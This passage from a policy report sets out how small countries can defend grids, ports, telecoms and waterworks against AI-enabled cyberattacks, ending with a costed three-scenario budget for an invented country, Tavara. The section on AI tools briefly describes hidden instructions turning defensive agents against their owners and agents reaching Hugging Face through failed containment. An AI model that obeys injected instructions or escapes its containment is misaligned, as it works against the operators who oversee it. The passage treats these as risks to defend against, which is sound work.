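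Wind farms and remote pumping stations usually depend on a phone company's links and can't disconnect completely. ASD advises treating those links as potentially hostile and encrypting the traffic with a separate device, rather than relying on functions built into OT equipment. This would probably have hindered the intruders who reached the smaller Polish heating plant through a private mobile network. Another option is a data diode, hardware that lets readings out but blocks all incoming traffic.

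Long isolation creates its own risks because systems miss patches, outside experts can see less, and staff carry in files on USB sticks that may be infected. Isolation also takes more labour than many small companies have. If a waterworks has 12 unstaffed sites and each needs three visits a day, at half an hour per visit including the drive, the visits take 18 hours of work a day. Its two technicians could not keep that up for a week, let alone three months. To operate manually, the waterworks therefore needs an agreement to borrow staff from neighbouring towns or call back retired operators, and those people have to practise on the real pumps.

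Neither agency's advice comes with measured results. The best example of manual recovery is still the smaller Polish plant.

### Moving cargo without the computers

Offline copies of its container list would let a port manage better than Costa Rica's customs officers did with paper alone. Every few hours, the port's system would export a list of the containers in the yard, where each one is, and whether customs and the shipping line have released it. The port would store the list on a computer with no network connection. If the main system failed at noon, clerks could still release every container cleared by the morning.

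The customs service needs a similar copy and the legal power to release goods before it collects the duty. It could let known importers take their cargo against a bank guarantee and pay later.

The port should also calculate how many trucks it can process a day using paper records. If it has six gate lanes open 16 hours a day and each truck takes ten minutes, it can handle 576. If it normally handles 1,500, more than 900 are left over every day and the yard soon fills. Officials need to decide beforehand which cargo goes first, probably medicine, fuel and food, and where to put the rest. A rehearsal on a quiet Sunday would show whether ten minutes is realistic. There seem to be no published trials of such procedures, even though the DP World stoppage in Australia happened at the gates, where paper procedures would help most.

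Ports and ships also rely on satellite signals for positioning, and phone masts and substations rely on them for precise time. Without these signals, a ship can use radar and visual marks, and a terminal can send people to check where containers are. An operator can install an atomic clock, which keeps a phone mast's timing accurate enough for about a day. Better AI models make little difference to jamming satellite signals, which takes a radio transmitter, but they make it easier to break into the servers that distribute time inside a company. The first step is therefore to protect those servers like any other critical system.

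### Helping small operators install fixes

Every sector needs to know what software it runs. A useful national inventory records each critical program's version, users and maker, the date when support ends, and a person to phone when a flaw is found. It should include ordinary products such as accounting software, because NotPetya spread through an accounting package. The government has to guard the list closely and keep a copy offline, because an attacker could use it to find vulnerable systems.

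The best evidence for any of these measures comes from a British team that scans 6,000 public bodies for about 1,000 types of weakness, tells the right person how to fix each one, and follows up until it is fixed. After the team started work, the median repair time for flaws in domain name records, which direct visitors to websites, fell from 50 days to 8, according to the UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession* (2026). For other flaws, it fell from 53 days to 32.

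The 40 per cent fall in repair time for other flaws is a better guide than the 84 per cent fall for domain records, which an administrator can often correct in minutes. The other flaws are more like those that infrastructure operators face. There was no comparison group, the government was reporting on its own service, and the scans cover only systems that face the internet. But a reduction of three weeks is large, and it didn't require a frontier model.

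UK Government Security's *Vulnerability Monitoring Service Authorisation Policy* also removed a legal obstacle by requiring government bodies to authorise the scans. A dependent state would need a similar rule for private phone companies and municipal waterworks.

A water company with two overworked technicians needs help fixing a vulnerability as well as a warning about it. The national team should test the patch on its own copy of the equipment, agree a time with the operator, then save the old settings and install the patch on site. If the pumps malfunction, the team should restore the old version. It should also carry spare firewalls to protect equipment that has no patch. Legislators must specify who pays if a repair interrupts the water supply, or cautious managers will refuse the help.

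In the United States, OpenAI has begun a pilot with a national information-sharing centre to train state and local defenders to use OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). The company is also working with more than 35 technology and security companies to put the models into their products, which may be how many foreign operators first get them. In its open letter, OpenAI recommends measuring progress by how many organisations are protected, how quickly they contain attacks and whether the fixes work. Those are better measures for a national team than the number of warnings it sends.

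### AI tools and the limits on them

AI can save the national team time. Woodward and Rogoyski write that companies that monitor clients' networks report cutting investigations from hours to minutes with AI. They also describe a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers knew about until Google's Big Sleep agent found it in July 2025. The maintainers fixed it before anyone could exploit it. IAPS cites research in which AI agents outperformed human testers on live networks.

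These results come mostly from skilled organisations. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strongest results are still in pilots and controlled settings. It also reports some experts' warning that AI introduces new flaws in more than 10 per cent of the code it writes. A national team can let a model sort alerts and suggest repairs to a customs platform, but an engineer should test each repair before it goes live.

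Operators also have to control the agents they install. CSIS warns that attackers can turn a defensive system against its owner with hidden instructions or mislead it with false data. Cairncross told chief executives to find out who has authorised the agents on their systems and in their supply chains, what those agents may access and where they run.

Under this plan, a grid company gives each AI agent a named owner and its own account. The agent can read logs, but it can't write to the control system, connect to the internet or delete the record of its own actions. Ordinary software outside the model enforces these limits, because a hidden instruction may cause the model to ignore a rule in its prompt. If the agent recommends opening a circuit breaker, an engineer checks the reason against instruments that the agent can't alter.

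Woodward and Rogoyski point out that any organisation can practise this kind of containment without owning a frontier model. They say OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face because people failed to contain them. No study seems to have measured how many incidents these controls prevent in working infrastructure.

Human approval can also become a formality, because an engineer who has accepted 200 good recommendations may not look hard at the next one. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, expect AI to displace staff in critical infrastructure gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene. A company can test for the first problem by including a harmful recommendation in a simulator exercise, and for the second by switching its AI off for a day every few months, which also prepares it for losing access to a foreign model.

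### Rebuilding after an attack

Some attacks will succeed, and how long the outage lasts will depend on preparation. ASD wants operators to keep tested offline copies of the software, settings and procedures for every vital system, and to store spare equipment near where they will need it. A backup that nobody has restored may not work. The best test is to give the disks, spare machines and written instructions to engineers who did not prepare them, and time how long they take to restore the system.

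An operator should keep backups from several dates, not just the most recent. Ukraine's security service said the attackers had been inside Kyivstar since at least May 2023, seven months before they struck, so restoring the previous night's backup could have let them back in. The operator should also keep clean copies of its software from the maker, and review saved settings before reloading them.

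Kyivstar restored its last service, international roaming, a week after the attack (Ukrainska Pravda's *Kyivstar mobile operator restores 100% of services* (2023)). Ukraine's security service, the SSU, said that a longer outage might have overwhelmed the other networks, and that it had helped stop several further attempts to damage the company during the repairs. A recovery plan therefore needs one team to rebuild and another to watch for the intruders' return.

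Small countries could share those people. A regional response team might have 20 specialists in telecom cores, industrial controllers and customs software, whom no single member could keep busy. Members would have to settle in advance who pays, how the team enters the country and what it may see, so that they don't have to negotiate access to a police interception system during an outage. Lithuania leads such a team for several EU countries. The team agreed to help Ukraine in February 2022, but Russia invaded two days later, so the case is weak evidence of how well sharing works.

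Sharing specialists works best when members need help at different times. AI agents may attack every country in a region at once, and then each government will want to keep its own specialists at home. The agreement should set the order in which members get help, and each member still needs enough engineers to manage the first few days alone.

### Spending $50 million

An invented country, Tavara, shows how a government with limited money has to choose among these measures. It has 20 million people, one grid operator, one main port, and two phone companies with 12 million and 8 million subscribers. Town councils run about 150 waterworks, and a local contractor wrote the customs platform. The government has $50 million to spend over three years. For simplicity, this budget covers all the measures, though a real government would make profitable phone companies pay their share.

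These prices are rough assumptions. Tavara spends $1.2 million on login keys for 20,000 staff and another $1.8 million on scanning and taking exposed logins off the internet. Forty repair engineers at $60,000 a year cost $7.2 million over three years, plus $800,000 for travel and test equipment. Staffing four monitoring desks day and night takes about 20 people, who cost $3.6 million over the same period, plus $400,000 for tools. The $12 million for separate networks is the least certain price, because nobody will know how interconnected the existing networks are until engineers have traced the cables.

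The best order depends on what happens to AI:

- **Access kept.** Tavara can rent the best American models throughout.
- **Access lost.** It can't use American models, and foreign cloud companies won't run a substitute for it. The best open-weight model is several months behind.
- **Open models equal the frontier.** Anyone can download a model as good as the best closed one, including criminals, and data centres in several countries will rent Tavara the computers to run it.

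The numbers show the order in which Tavara should buy until the $50 million runs out.

| Purchase | Three-year cost | Access kept | Access lost | Open models equal the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login keys, closing exposed logins, scanning | $3 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| National repair team | $8 million | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Offline copies, spares, recovery drills | $9 million | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Separate networks for OT and telecom management | $12 million | 4 | 3 | 3 |
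| Monitoring day and night | $4 million | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Regional team, roaming tests, second SIM cards | $2 million | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Rented AI model | $2 million | 5 | Unavailable | 6 |
| Replacing unsupported equipment | $10 million | 8 | Not bought | 7 |
| Computers to run a model at home | $12 million | Not bought | 6 | Not bought |
| Backup timing and positioning | $5 million | Not bought | Not bought | Not bought |

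Login keys and scanning come first in every case because they are cheap and block methods that attackers still use. If Tavara keeps its access, the repair team comes second, since a frontier model will produce long lists of flaws to fix. The model itself is a small expense. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run in AISI's hardened network cost $168, so $2 million would pay for nearly 12,000 mock attacks, far more than 40 engineers could act on. Tavara should ask for training and technical help as well as accounts, since OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* combines them with subsidised access.

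Recovery and separate networks become higher priorities in the other two cases because Tavara has to expect more successful break-ins. If it loses access, some attackers will have better models than its defenders. If open models catch up, any gang can attempt attacks that only a few closed models can carry out now, and even a careful operator can't realistically keep every intruder out.

Recovery spending is also the easiest to justify financially. If a shutdown of the port and customs costs Tavara $10 million a day, the $9 million pays for itself by shortening one shutdown by a day. If the chance of such an attack in three years is only one in ten, the spending would have to shorten the shutdown by nine days to break even. That seems achievable, since Costa Rica's customs platform was down for about two months.

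Tavara faces its hardest choice if it loses access, because it can't afford both its own computers and the replacement of old equipment. The table puts the computers first because the customs platform has no foreign maker to search it for flaws, whereas a separate network gives the old equipment some protection. The price of the computers could change this decision. Tavara has allowed $12 million for 64 accelerators with power and staff, but published figures suggest the hardware alone could cost from $2 million to $15 million. If the whole installation cost $3 million, Tavara could buy it and still replace nine-tenths of the old equipment. A supplier's quotation is therefore worth getting before ministers debate sovereignty.

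The third case also assumes that foreign data centres would serve Tavara. If they refused, it would need its own computers in that case too. Backup timing and positioning are left out in every case because AI adds little to the danger of jamming. A country whose neighbour regularly jams satellite signals should rank these backups much higher.

Six purchases, together costing $38 million, appear in all three plans: login keys and scanning, the repair team, recovery, separate networks, monitoring, and a small package of regional help, roaming tests and second SIM cards. Tavara can commit to these now without predicting what Washington or Moonshot will do. It should hold most of the other $12 million for a year while it gets quotations and tests whether a model helps its own engineers.

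Any unsupported firewall that faces the internet needs replacing at once, even if that uses some of the reserve. Tavara should also download the best open-weight model whose licence permits it now. A model the size of Kimi K3 takes up less than six terabytes, which fits on a disk costing a few hundred dollars.
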